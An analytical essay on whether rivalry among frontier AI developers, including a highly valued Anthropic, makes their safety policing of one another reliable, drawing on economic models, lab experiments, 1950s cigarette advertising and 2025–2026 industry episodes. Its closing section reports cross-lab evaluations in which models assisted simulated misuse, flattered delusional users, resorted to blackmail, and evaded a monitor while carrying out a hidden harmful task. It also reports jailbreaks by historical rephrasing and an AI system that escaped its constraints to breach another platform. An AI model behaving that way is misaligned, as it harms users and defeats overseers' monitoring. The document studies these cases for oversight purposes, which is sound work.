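# Does a dominant, highly valued AI developer make its competitors' safety policing more or less reliable?

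## The question, its terms and the AI market in late 2026

Self-policing by competitors is safety oversight that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) carry out themselves, by criticising and testing one another's systems, reporting their own failures, and setting joint standards. It matters most among frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google, and a few others such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies compete for the same customers. People disagree about whether that competition exposes safety faults or encourages silence and delay, and the answer may change when one company is worth far more than most of its rivals.

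The dispute now bears on policy in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits that no court can enforce. "They're going to police themselves," he told reporters, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had rejected calls for more federal regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*, although the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just backed a slower pace of development. He still sees a role for the state. He told Time magazine that the Justice Department and the FBI were the guardrail for companies that "do bad things", according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

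Prosecutors, though, mostly act after something has gone wrong, and only if they learn of it. If a developer hides a dangerous fault and no rival finds it, prosecutors have nothing to investigate. So even this arrangement depends on what the companies disclose.

### What self-policing covers

Trump said that day that the companies would police themselves. He also said, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He used the two phrases as if they were interchangeable, but they describe different jobs, and a company has different reasons to do each one well or badly.

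A developer acts on rivals when it criticizes them publicly, complains about them to regulators, or runs its own safety tests on their models, which is called cross-evaluation. A company that exposes a rival's fault may win some of the rival's customers.

In safety disclosure, a company reports on itself by publishing information about a model's risks, test results, safeguards or incidents, and it bears the consequences of doing so. For example, on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 and said internal testing had shown that the model fell short of safety standards.

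The remaining activity is agreeing on standards, in which companies decide together which tests to run, what to publish, or how fast to go. Such an agreement can commit every signatory to candour, but it can also let them all settle on weak standards.

The activities are easy to confuse. Musk described the September accord as companies "grading each other's homework", but NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists three steps: internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's own board. The accord is an agreement among rivals about how each will check itself, and none of the listed steps gives a competitor a role.

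### What counts as reliable

Reliability is the share of serious safety faults, among those a developer knows of or could find, that become public accurately and soon enough to act on. Suppose one developer's models have ten such faults in a given year. Four never become public, two are described too mildly for anyone to take them seriously, and one comes out after the damage is done. The other three are reported accurately and in time, so reliability is three in ten, even though the public heard about six.

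Without the words "or could find", a developer could score well by running no tests, because it would have nothing to report.

Outsiders can rarely calculate the fraction, because they see only the faults that surfaced. Many disclosures in one year may mean that the models got worse or that the companies became more open, and the count alone doesn't show which. Much of the evidence therefore has to be indirect. It comes from what the companies stand to gain or lose, from experiments in which the researcher knows each product's true quality, and from older industries where hidden faults eventually came out.

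One recent case shows the gap between private and public knowledge. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, people inside the company had expected trouble, but the public learned of their warnings from a newspaper only after the hacking. By the definition above, that is a failure of reliability, even though the information eventually came out.

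### Who leads, and by which measure

A dominant developer is well ahead of its rivals in capability, revenue or market value. Capability is what a company's models can do, usually measured by shared tests. Revenue is what customers paid over a given period. Market value, or valuation, is what investors think the whole company is worth, and for AI developers most of it depends on expected future profits.

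Each measure matters to safety for a different reason. A developer with a long lead in capability can spend a few months on testing without losing first place. A developer with high revenue has many customers who could leave. A high market value means shareholders, who often include the staff, can lose a great deal in a day after one piece of bad news.

Anthropic's market value makes it the most relevant company to this question. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $81.3 billion, a record, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The banks running the sale later exercised an option to buy more shares, which brought the total raised to $93.5 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To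 Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

The share price has swung widely since. It fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), then rose about 70% in nine days to a record close of $126.00 on 4 December. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), from a German stock-market site, put the market value at that price at about $1.66 trillion. This looks lower than the first-day value only because it seems to leave out options and restricted shares, since it implies about 13 billion shares and the listing figures imply about 18 billion. Counting all 18 billion, the company was worth nearly $2.3 trillion. Because the price moves this much, an argument about how a high valuation affects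 a company's conduct should not rely on any single day's figure.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so its valuation comes from what private investors agree to pay. In early November it closed the first $11 billion of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the company was valued at $852 billion in March and had hoped for $1.4 trillion in this round. In early December it was still raising money at $1.25 trillion, but the target for the round had been cut to at most $20 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%*. Anthropic is thus worth between a third and four fifths more than OpenAI, its closest rival, depending on how one counts the shares.

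xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share and a value of $1.77 trillion. Its closing price of $137.92 on 30 November implies about $1.8 trillion, more than Anthropic on the narrow count and less on the wide one. How much of that investors would pay for xAI alone is anyone's guess.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is larger than any of these. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) gives Alphabet's weight in the Nasdaq 100 share index as 9.19%, between those of Nvidia and Microsoft. Gulf News put those two companies at $3.6 trillion and $3.8 trillion in November. Index weights follow market value only loosely, but the gap between Alphabet and the others is too wide for that to matter much. Anthropic is the most valuable company only among those that do little besides build AI models.

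Anthropic's revenue is now clearly higher than OpenAI's. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus, while press reports put OpenAI at about $10 billion. OpenAI was still slightly ahead at the start of the year, and the two grew at nearly the same rate in the third quarter. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, almost 20% below its target. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and has committed to buying about $895 billion of computing capacity. Its valuation of more than a trillion dollars therefore depends on investors expecting very large profits later.

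A lead in capability is the hardest to establish. Gulf News counts Anthropic's Claude models among the most powerful in the world, but that does not mean they are well ahead of the rest, and it notes that the company once trailed OpenAI and Google. The leader by value therefore does not dominate on every measure. Anthropic has a solid lead over OpenAI in revenue and a large but unstable one in valuation. In capability, it belongs to the leading group, though it did not always.

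These rivals also have financial ties to one another. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity. If a Google executive learned of a serious fault in Claude, publishing it might bring Google new customers, but it might also lower the value of Google's shares in Anthropic and put a large contract at risk.

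### Why buyers cannot see safety

A business that pays for an AI model knows the price, can time the answers, and after a few weeks has a fair idea of how well the model does the work. Safety is much harder to judge. Serious failures are rare, so a customer may go a year without seeing one. Some appear only in conditions that ordinary use seldom produces, such as when a model works unattended for hours with access to other computers. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including test results, activity logs, staff warnings and unreleased versions. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

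The cancelled Astra 6.1 fits the description. OpenAI's own tests found the problem. If the company had released the model without disclosing it, customers would have had no easy way to find out.

Buyers who cannot inspect an AI developer's safety rely on its reputation. Even specialists disagree about whether Anthropic, the developer best known for safety, deserves its reputation, so an ordinary purchasing department is unlikely to do better. Mint reported that the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for caution while retreating from earlier commitments. The signatories included two Nobel laureates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to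 cause a catastrophe. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

Even if buyers were better informed, a second problem would remain, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. In July an OpenAI system escaped its constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI tested that system. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and the developer would bear a tenth of that damage through lawsuits and lost sales. The expected damage is $500 million, of which the developer's share is $50 million. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend up to $50 million to prevent the fault, even though preventing it is worth $500 million to everyone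 combined. Well-informed customers would do little to close this gap, because they mainly care about damage to themselves.

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on internet and society, is a critic of the September accord. He told NPR that the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions by frontier developers, and he wants legal liability and regulation instead of pledges. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised the same problem before the accord, during the mid-September debate over slowing AI development. She told MeriTalk that the companies need stronger incentives to keep their systems from harming individuals, critical infrastructure and society.

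### Two opposed answers

Those who trust competitors to police one another can argue that rivals have the skill to find faults that customers miss and a commercial reason to publish them. A very valuable leader should strengthen this effect, because it is the most rewarding target for criticism. It also has the most to lose from a scandal, so it should test carefully and admit problems early. Trump made the central point when he said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. If they do, the leader's success would show the others that caution is good for business.

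The opposing answer is that the same rivalry makes every developer hurry and gives each of them something to hide. Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to build ever more powerful models. She notes that Anthropic this year withdrew a pledge to halt or withhold models whose safety it could not guarantee, citing pressure from competitors as one reason. On this view, a huge valuation gives the leader more to lose by being honest, and the followers take less care so that they can catch up. The followers may also keep quiet about the leader's faults, because a scandal at one company can frighten customers away from all of them. Murgia does find plenty of hostility between the two companies, but the quarrels she describes are over credit for a mathematical result, a Pentagon contract and a refusal to hold hands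 for a photograph, and very little of that would help anyone find a fault in a model.

Both sides accept that bad news costs a company more when its valuation is higher, but they disagree about whether the news would come out anyway. If a company expects a rival, an auditor or a journalist to find a fault, a higher valuation gives it more reason to fix the fault and disclose it first. If it expects to keep the fault hidden, a trillion-dollar valuation gives it a reason to say nothing.

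## When a competitor gains by exposing a rival's faults

A developer that finds a serious fault in a rival's model can publish it or keep quiet, and it will usually do whichever benefits it more. Economists have studied a general version of this choice since the 1980s. They ask under what conditions an audience learns the truth when several interested parties hold evidence and all want to sway that audience.

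### Who wants the fact known

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who offer an audience evidence that it can verify. They found that if the audience knows which facts matter and what each party wants, it can treat silence on any of those facts as bad news, and even a single party may then have to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. An audience that doesn't know which facts matter can't notice when one is missing. Adding a second party generally doesn't help unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, in which case each discloses what the other leaves out.

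Most buyers of AI models don't know which safety facts to ask about, so what they learn depends a lot on how opposed the developers' interests are.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) argue in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* that competition reveals the truth when, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the audience to believe it. If the audience holds a false belief, the party that prefers the truth has proof and will produce it, so the false belief can't last. For example, if Democratic newspapers always want to report Republican scandals and Republican newspapers always want to report Democratic ones, every scandal comes out.

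This condition fails when all developers share a fault. Suppose a simple trick makes every company's model ignore its safety rules. No developer would want customers to learn of it, because even developers who compete over whose model is better share an interest in customers believing that AI models are safe to buy.

The audience also has to hear from all sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the Crédit Mobilier affair of the 1870s, in which a New York newspaper revealed bribes to mostly Republican congressmen. Republican papers called the story a lie and printed fewer of the facts, so people who read only a Republican paper learned much less in the first weeks. Many city readers took several papers and could piece the story together. A company that hears about AI safety mainly from its own supplier's sales staff is like a reader with only one paper.

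Even when companies' interests are opposed, it matters whose product each company can reveal information about. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows this with an example of two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either say nothing or run a test that shows every patient whether its own drug will work for them.

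If neither company tests its drug, they split the patients who always buy, and each sells to 25% of the market. If only the first company tests, it keeps the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. The other 80% learn that it won't work for them. Half of these always buy something, so they take the untested drug, and the second company sells to 40% of the market. The rest buy nothing. If both test, each sells to 34%. Their combined sales are highest when both test, but each company sells more by not testing, whether the other stays silent (25% rather than 20%) or tests (40% rather than 34%). So neither tests. A cartel would maximize combined sales by testing both drugs, so patients would learn more than they do under competition.

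The only change in this case is that each company can also test the other's drug. A company that reveals its rival's results moves from 25% to 40% if the rival does nothing, and from 20% to 34% if the rival has done the same to it. Each company therefore exposes the other, and patients learn everything.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want, if each party acting alone can always produce as much information as all of them could together. If a party can reveal information only about its own product, collusion would inform people better in some markets.

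AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can buy access to a rival's released model and test it but can't inspect the evidence the rival keeps to itself. Competitors could not have found the fault that led OpenAI to cancel Astra 6.1, because the model never went on sale. Exposure by rivals can work for faults that show up in a product on the market, but the silent version of the drug example is a better guide to faults inside the company.

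### When a critic can exaggerate

These results assume that nobody can lie. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested that favourable case in a laboratory with 197 University of Arizona students. A computer picked one ball from three red and seven blue, and a player called the receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. A persuader earned money only when the receiver guessed red, and chose one of three detectors. The first was always right, the second identified every red ball but also reported a fifth of the blue balls as red, and the third reported nothing. The receiver saw the chosen detector and its report.

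In a second treatment, another persuader moved next. This persuader earned money when the receiver guessed blue, and had similar detectors slanted the other way.

A lone persuader should choose the slanted detector. It shows red 44% of the time, although only 30% of the balls are red. A receiver who sees red should still believe it, because 68% of those readings are right. If an opponent can reply, theory predicts that the first persuader will switch to the accurate detector and the receiver will learn the ball's color.

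Wu and Ye found that adding a second persuader helped receivers guess correctly. The rate at which a perfectly rational receiver could have guessed correctly from the evidence shown rose from 87.9% to 95.6%, and the actual rate rose from 86% to 93%. But first persuaders who faced an opponent still chose the slanted detector more often than any other, and they contributed only 27% of the extra information, while second persuaders contributed 73%. The threat of a reply had little effect on first persuaders because opponents did not always make the best reply and receivers did not always follow it. In practice, first persuaders earned the same from the slanted detector as from the accurate one.

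In the laboratory, an opponent who replied most of the time added useful evidence but did not make the first speaker much more candid. This weakens the hope that a leading developer will disclose its faults early because it expects rivals to find them.

Commercial critics can also stretch the truth, though doing so takes effort and can hurt their reputation. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed parties with opposed interests who can misreport, but who face greater difficulty and reputational harm the further they stray from the truth. The audience can learn everything in equilibrium, but only if it holds the strange belief that anyone who sends an unexpected report has deliberately harmed himself. Under more sensible beliefs, the audience learns only part of the information. Each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and an audience with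 two conflicting reports can conclude only that the truth lies somewhere between them.

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested this situation in a 30-round experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and a decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative without seeing it. Two senders knew the number. The first gained 800 points if the guess was "positive", and the second gained 800 if it was "negative". A sender could report a false number but lost about 8 points for each unit of exaggeration, so a lie of up to 96 units could still bring a net gain. In one treatment only the first sender could report, and in the other both did.

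Decision-makers guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two, and competition had no significant effect on their earnings. With two senders, 95% of guesses were right when the reports pointed the same way, but only 49% were right when they conflicted, about the same as chance. These averages imply that the two reports agreed in only a little over half the rounds. Senders told the exact truth 56.5% of the time when alone and 49.2% when competing, and each group's total spending on misreporting roughly doubled, from 86 points a round to 182.

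Albertazzi and colleagues review earlier laboratory experiments, which had mixed results. In some, a second expert brought out more information, in one case nearly all of it, but in others decisions did not improve.

The Arizona and Trento experiments differ in several ways, so lying can't explain all of the gap between their results. Still, the receiver in Arizona knew exactly how each detector could err, while the decision-maker in Trento saw two numbers and couldn't check either. If a developer publishes the exact steps that make a rival's model fail, outsiders can repeat them. If it only says that the rival is reckless, and the rival denies it, customers are left with two conflicting reports.

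### What exposure pays

Even if the evidence is solid and people believe it, the critic must still gain more than it loses by exposing the fault. The following example uses invented numbers.

A rival reveals a fault in the product of a target company with a share *L* of the market, and a fraction *a* of the target's customers leave. Of those who leave, a fraction *d* switch to the remaining companies in proportion to each company's size, and the rest stop buying the product altogether. The news also frightens customers across the industry, reducing demand for every company by a fraction *m*, which is the industry-wide spillover.

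The remaining companies together hold 1 − *L* of the market and receive *d·a·L* in new business. Each of them therefore grows by *d·a·L*/(1 − *L*) of its own size and loses *m* of it. Before any costs, exposure pays when

*d·a·L*/(1 − *L*) > *m*.

With *a* = 0.10, *d* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.03, if the target has half the market, the left side is 0.08 and the critic gains from exposing it. If the target has a quarter, the left side is 0.027 and the critic doesn't gain. The critic breaks even when the target has about 27% of the market. The critic's size affects how much it gains, but not whether it gains. The table gives four cases, with all amounts as a percentage of total market revenue.

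| Target's share | Critic's share | Critic wins from target | Critic loses to spillover | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2.00% | 0.75% | +1.25% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.80% | 0.30% | +0.50% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.67% | 0.75% | −0.08% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.44% | 1.50% | −1.06% |

The last row shows what a leader gains by criticising a small rival. A company with half the market can win little from a competitor with a tenth of it, and it has a lot to lose if customers start to distrust the whole industry. So a dominant leader is the company that others gain most by criticising, and also the one least likely to criticise anyone else. This makes it the wrong company to rely on to expose dangerous faults in its smaller rivals, even though its staff may be the best qualified to do so.

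Exposure also costs money. The critic needs people to run the tests and lawyers to check the wording, and it may sour relations with a company it does business with. If these costs total 0.8% of market revenue, the critic with a quarter of the market still gains 0.45%, but the critic with a tenth would lose 0.3%, so it keeps quiet.

A worse problem for critics is that rivals who stay silent gain just as much without paying for the exposure. Suppose the leader has half the market and five rivals have a tenth each. Exposing the leader's faults would bring the five rivals a total of 2.5% of market revenue, three times what it costs. But each rival would gain only 0.5%, which is less than the cost, so none of them acts. Gentzkow and Kamenica note the same weakness in their own theory, which assumes that evidence is free. When evidence is costly and everyone benefits from it, it becomes a public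 good, and companies produce too little of it.

Larger rivals have a different difficulty, because each gains more if the other exposes the leader. If two rivals each hold a quarter of the market, either would gain 0.45% by exposing the leader but 1.25% if the other did so instead. If each must decide without knowing what the other will do, and both reason alike, each stays silent with a probability of 64%, the rate at which speaking and waiting bring the same average gain. The fault then stays hidden 41% of the time, although either company could have profited by revealing it.

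Newspapers escape this trap. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a model by Besley and Prat in which a government tries to pay every newspaper to drop a damaging story. A paper that refuses becomes the only one with the story and takes all the revenue from it, so the government must offer each paper that full amount. If the story is worth $10 million and the government would pay $35 million to bury it, it can pay off three papers but not four. In 1971, after a court stopped the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, three television networks turned the documents down. The *Washington Post* printed them and gained a national reputation as a result.

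A newspaper that exposes a company's faults can sell the story itself, while an AI developer that exposes a rival gains mainly by winning the rival's customers, who may go elsewhere. The developer therefore has less to gain from speaking than a newspaper does, and less money would buy its silence. A dominant developer that invests in its rivals or buys from them can also pay for their silence in ways that don't look like a bribe.

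Fear of retaliation can also keep a critic quiet. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties speak in turn, each may stay silent because its own revelation would provoke others. In the example, suppose the leader responds by exposing an equally bad fault in the critic with a quarter of the market. If we ignore the small shift in shares after the first round, the critic loses 2.5% in departing customers and another 0.75% to the second scare, which turns its gain of 1.25% into a loss of 2%. Retaliating would cost the leader only about 0.17% of market revenue. That isn't worthwhile for a single quarrel, but a leader that expects many critics might accept the loss to discourage the rest.

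Shared faults reduce the critic's gain the most. If customers learn that every company's model has the same defect, *m* rises, and when *m* reaches 0.08, no competitor gains even from exposing a leader with half the market. *d* probably falls too, because customers who leave have nowhere safer to go. Even if *m* stays at 0.03, a fall in *d* from 0.8 to 0.3 would eliminate the gain.

The leader's valuation doesn't directly affect any of this, because *L* is a share of customers, and a company can be worth far more than its rivals without selling far more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 1.7 times OpenAI's. If they were the only two developers in the market, each would gain by exposing the other. If other developers held a third of the market, Anthropic would have about 42% and OpenAI about 25%. On the invented figures, OpenAI would then gain by exposing Anthropic,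 and Anthropic would lose slightly by exposing OpenAI. A high valuation might matter more if it is the *critic's*, because investors who count on many years of profit from each new customer will care less about a one-off bill for testing and lawyers.

### Cigarette makers and the cancer scare

The American cigarette market of the early 1950s is a good test of this reasoning, because all the companies sold a product with the same deadly fault. On the usual view, they should have kept quiet about it, since a company that truthfully disputed a rival's claim that its cigarettes were harmless would have had to admit that its own were unsafe.

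In *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, Calfee (1985), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, argued that the usual view is wrong. He reasoned that a company that stirs up fear of smoking bears only part of the damage, because the fear hurts every brand. If the company also persuades smokers that its own brand is less dangerous, it may gain more than it loses. Small companies are the most likely to try this.

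The opportunity came when two studies in 1950 showed a strong link between smoking and lung cancer, and scientists in 1953 used cigarette tar to cause cancer in laboratory animals. Six companies controlled the cigarette market. The two largest, R. J. Reynolds and American Tobacco, together had 59% of it in 1954, and P. Lorillard, one of the smallest, had 6%.

According to Calfee's *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, Lorillard then launched Kent, a filter cigarette, in 1952 and showed in television advertisements the dark stain that smoke left on the filter. Philip Morris promised a cigarette that "takes the fear out of smoking". All four smaller companies used this "fear advertising", as the trade called it, and the two dominant ones never did. Cigarette sales per person had risen almost without a break since 1931, but they fell 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954.

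A small change to the invented example shows why the companies split as they did. Lorillard's advertisements for Kent attacked all the leading brands at once and offered Kent as the alternative, so Lorillard did not have to share the customers it frightened away. Suppose such a campaign moves 0.8% of all rivals' customers to the advertiser and shrinks the whole market by 3%. A company with 6% of the market gains 0.75% of market revenue and loses 0.18%, which leaves it almost a tenth bigger. A company with 30% gains 0.56% and loses 0.9%. The break-even share is about 21%. The two dominant companies averaged about 30% each, and the other four about 10%.

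Most of the companies that ran these campaigns didn't increase their sales. Brown and Williamson, one of the smallest companies and the only one that concentrated on filter brands, was the only one of the six whose sales rose in 1954. The other three smaller companies may have lost less than they would have by staying quiet while competitors attacked them, but the sales figures can't show whether they did. The figures also can't show how much of the fall in sales came from the advertisements and how much from the cancer research, which newspapers covered widely. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* helps somewhat by examining the companies' share prices around six events between 1950 and 1965. It finds that fear advertising lowered the companies' market value in 1953–54, as the first cancer studies had in 1950.

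So rivals did speak out about a fault they shared, and doing so hurt the whole industry. This is the best evidence for policing by competitors, but it has two serious qualifications.

When cigarette makers competed over safety, the public heard more about the danger of cigarettes in general, but also many false claims about which ones to buy. An advertiser had to frighten smokers and then reassure them about its own brand, and the reassurance was often worthless. Liggett & Myers called its new filter "just what the doctor ordered", and Chesterfield's advertisements announced that smoking the brand did not harm the nose, throat or "accessory organs".

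The other is that the companies did not discover the fault themselves, which Calfee explains by free-riding. Teaching the public about a new danger of smoking is expensive, and every competitor can then exploit the lesson. Advertisers therefore stuck to what smokers already half knew, which before 1950 meant coughs and sore throats. They began to mention cancer only after medical researchers had borne the cost of finding the link. Competition then spread the news widely and fast. AI developers are better placed, since they have the staff and equipment to find faults in one another's released models, but they face the same temptation to let someone else pay for the search.

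Critics from outside a market can be blunter than competitors, because they don't lose sales when demand for the product falls. In the 1920s American Tobacco told Americans to "reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet". Candy makers responded with advertisements that no cigarette company would have run against a rival, warning that a cigarette would poison every organ of the body with nicotine and put nails in the smoker's coffin.

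Fear advertising ended when the FTC stepped in. In the autumn of 1954 it circulated draft rules that banned any mention of throats, lungs or doctors, and any claim about tar or nicotine without scientific proof. The companies complied within months, and sales recovered in 1955. Calfee argues that the rules helped the industry, which had been unable to stop the attacks by itself. He was a committed critic of this kind of regulation, and many of the claims that the FTC banned were misleading. But what happened to Kent supports his view. Smokers kept switching to filter cigarettes, which grew from 10% of the market in 1954 to 35% in 1957, but could no longer compare the brands. In 1955 tests, Kent gave off six times as much tar as in 1952. By 1957 most filter cigarettes gave off at least as much tar as those without filters. Competitors had not revealed this before *Consumer Reports*, *Reader's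 Digest* and congressional hearings did.

Those published measurements restarted the competition. For about two years the smaller companies advertised their tar figures against one another's. They mostly used the magazines' numbers, which they could not easily distort in their own favour. The average tar and nicotine content of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959. Whatever the effect on smokers' health, the companies changed the product quickly once outsiders published a number that customers could compare. The two largest companies also improved their filters but avoided mentioning tar.

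Early in 1960 the FTC announced that it had negotiated a "voluntary" ban on tar and nicotine claims with all six companies. Tests by *Reader's Digest* in 1961 and 1963 found almost no further improvement. In 1966 the FTC allowed the figures again. The industry's advertising code still banned them, and its self-regulation group objected to the new policy. But two of the smaller companies soon left the group, and tar advertising resumed.

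## What AI developers have said and found about each other

Under the invented figures, small companies gain by exposing a leader, but a leader loses by exposing a small company. AI developers have publicly criticised or tested one another only a few times since mid-2025. Contrary to what those figures suggest, the bluntest attack came from staff at two larger companies and was aimed at a smaller one.

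### Grok 4's missing safety report

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing its safety tests and their results. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, shortly after its chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called xAI's approach "reckless" and "completely irresponsible", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*.

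Two of them were Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Barak noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even China's DeepSeek normally publish such cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought would make users emotionally dependent on it. Anyone could see that the card was missing and try the companion, so neither complaint required laboratory testing.

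xAI sold far less than either OpenAI or Anthropic, so the example predicts that both would keep quiet. But the critics were individual researchers posting under their own names, which cost their employers almost nothing. They also accused xAI of breaking a custom that the other developers kept, so the complaint was unlikely to put customers off AI in general. If anything, it made the rest of the industry look careful. The contrast was a little too kind, since Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google and OpenAI had each released models before publishing their cards.

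xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the card. In August it published one, along with a framework for managing risk. The blog ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. To guard against a model with harmful aims of its own, xAI relied on a test called MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure, and it would accept any model that was dishonest less than half the time. The blog added that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic cases anyway.

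xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, still reports tests for malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, nevertheless gave xAI a failing grade for safety and dropped it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with only a C+.

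The rivals' complaint may have helped lead xAI to release a document, but it wasn't the only pressure. xAI had said at the end of July that it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Nothing in the episode shows that Grok became safer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic came much closer to policing each other by testing each other's models. Anthropic ran its in-house safety tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each also tested its own models for comparison. OpenAI was the clear leader in revenue and valuation at the time.

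Each company tested the other's models through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. The testers had more access than an ordinary customer but much less than an employee. Anthropic's staff couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their tools didn't work with it.

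*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude that would not refuse requests played users in invented situations. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude scored them, usually without information about which model was being tested.

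GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, plan attacks on sporting events and write spyware, and a plain request was usually enough. In one conversation, a simulated wealth manager asked GPT-4.1 for a portfolio for a cautious 68-year-old widow. The model put 55% of her money into shares, including funds that triple the market's gains and losses, and calculated how much the firm's fees would rise.

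The other results did not all favour Anthropic:

- o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of these tests, though it refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.
- Every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up encouraging a user who seemed delusional.
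- In a staged situation in which a model could resort to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had changed the set-up for these two, so the figures can't be compared with those for other models.
- Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at secretly carrying out a harmful side task while a monitor watched. Anthropic put most of the gap down to OpenAI's models coping badly with its test equipment.

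In the other half, OpenAI (2025) found that both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a secret password from users who tried to trick them. They were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker against some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past worked best. For example, Claude refused to explain the most effective tactics for promoting racism but would list the ones that had worked historically.

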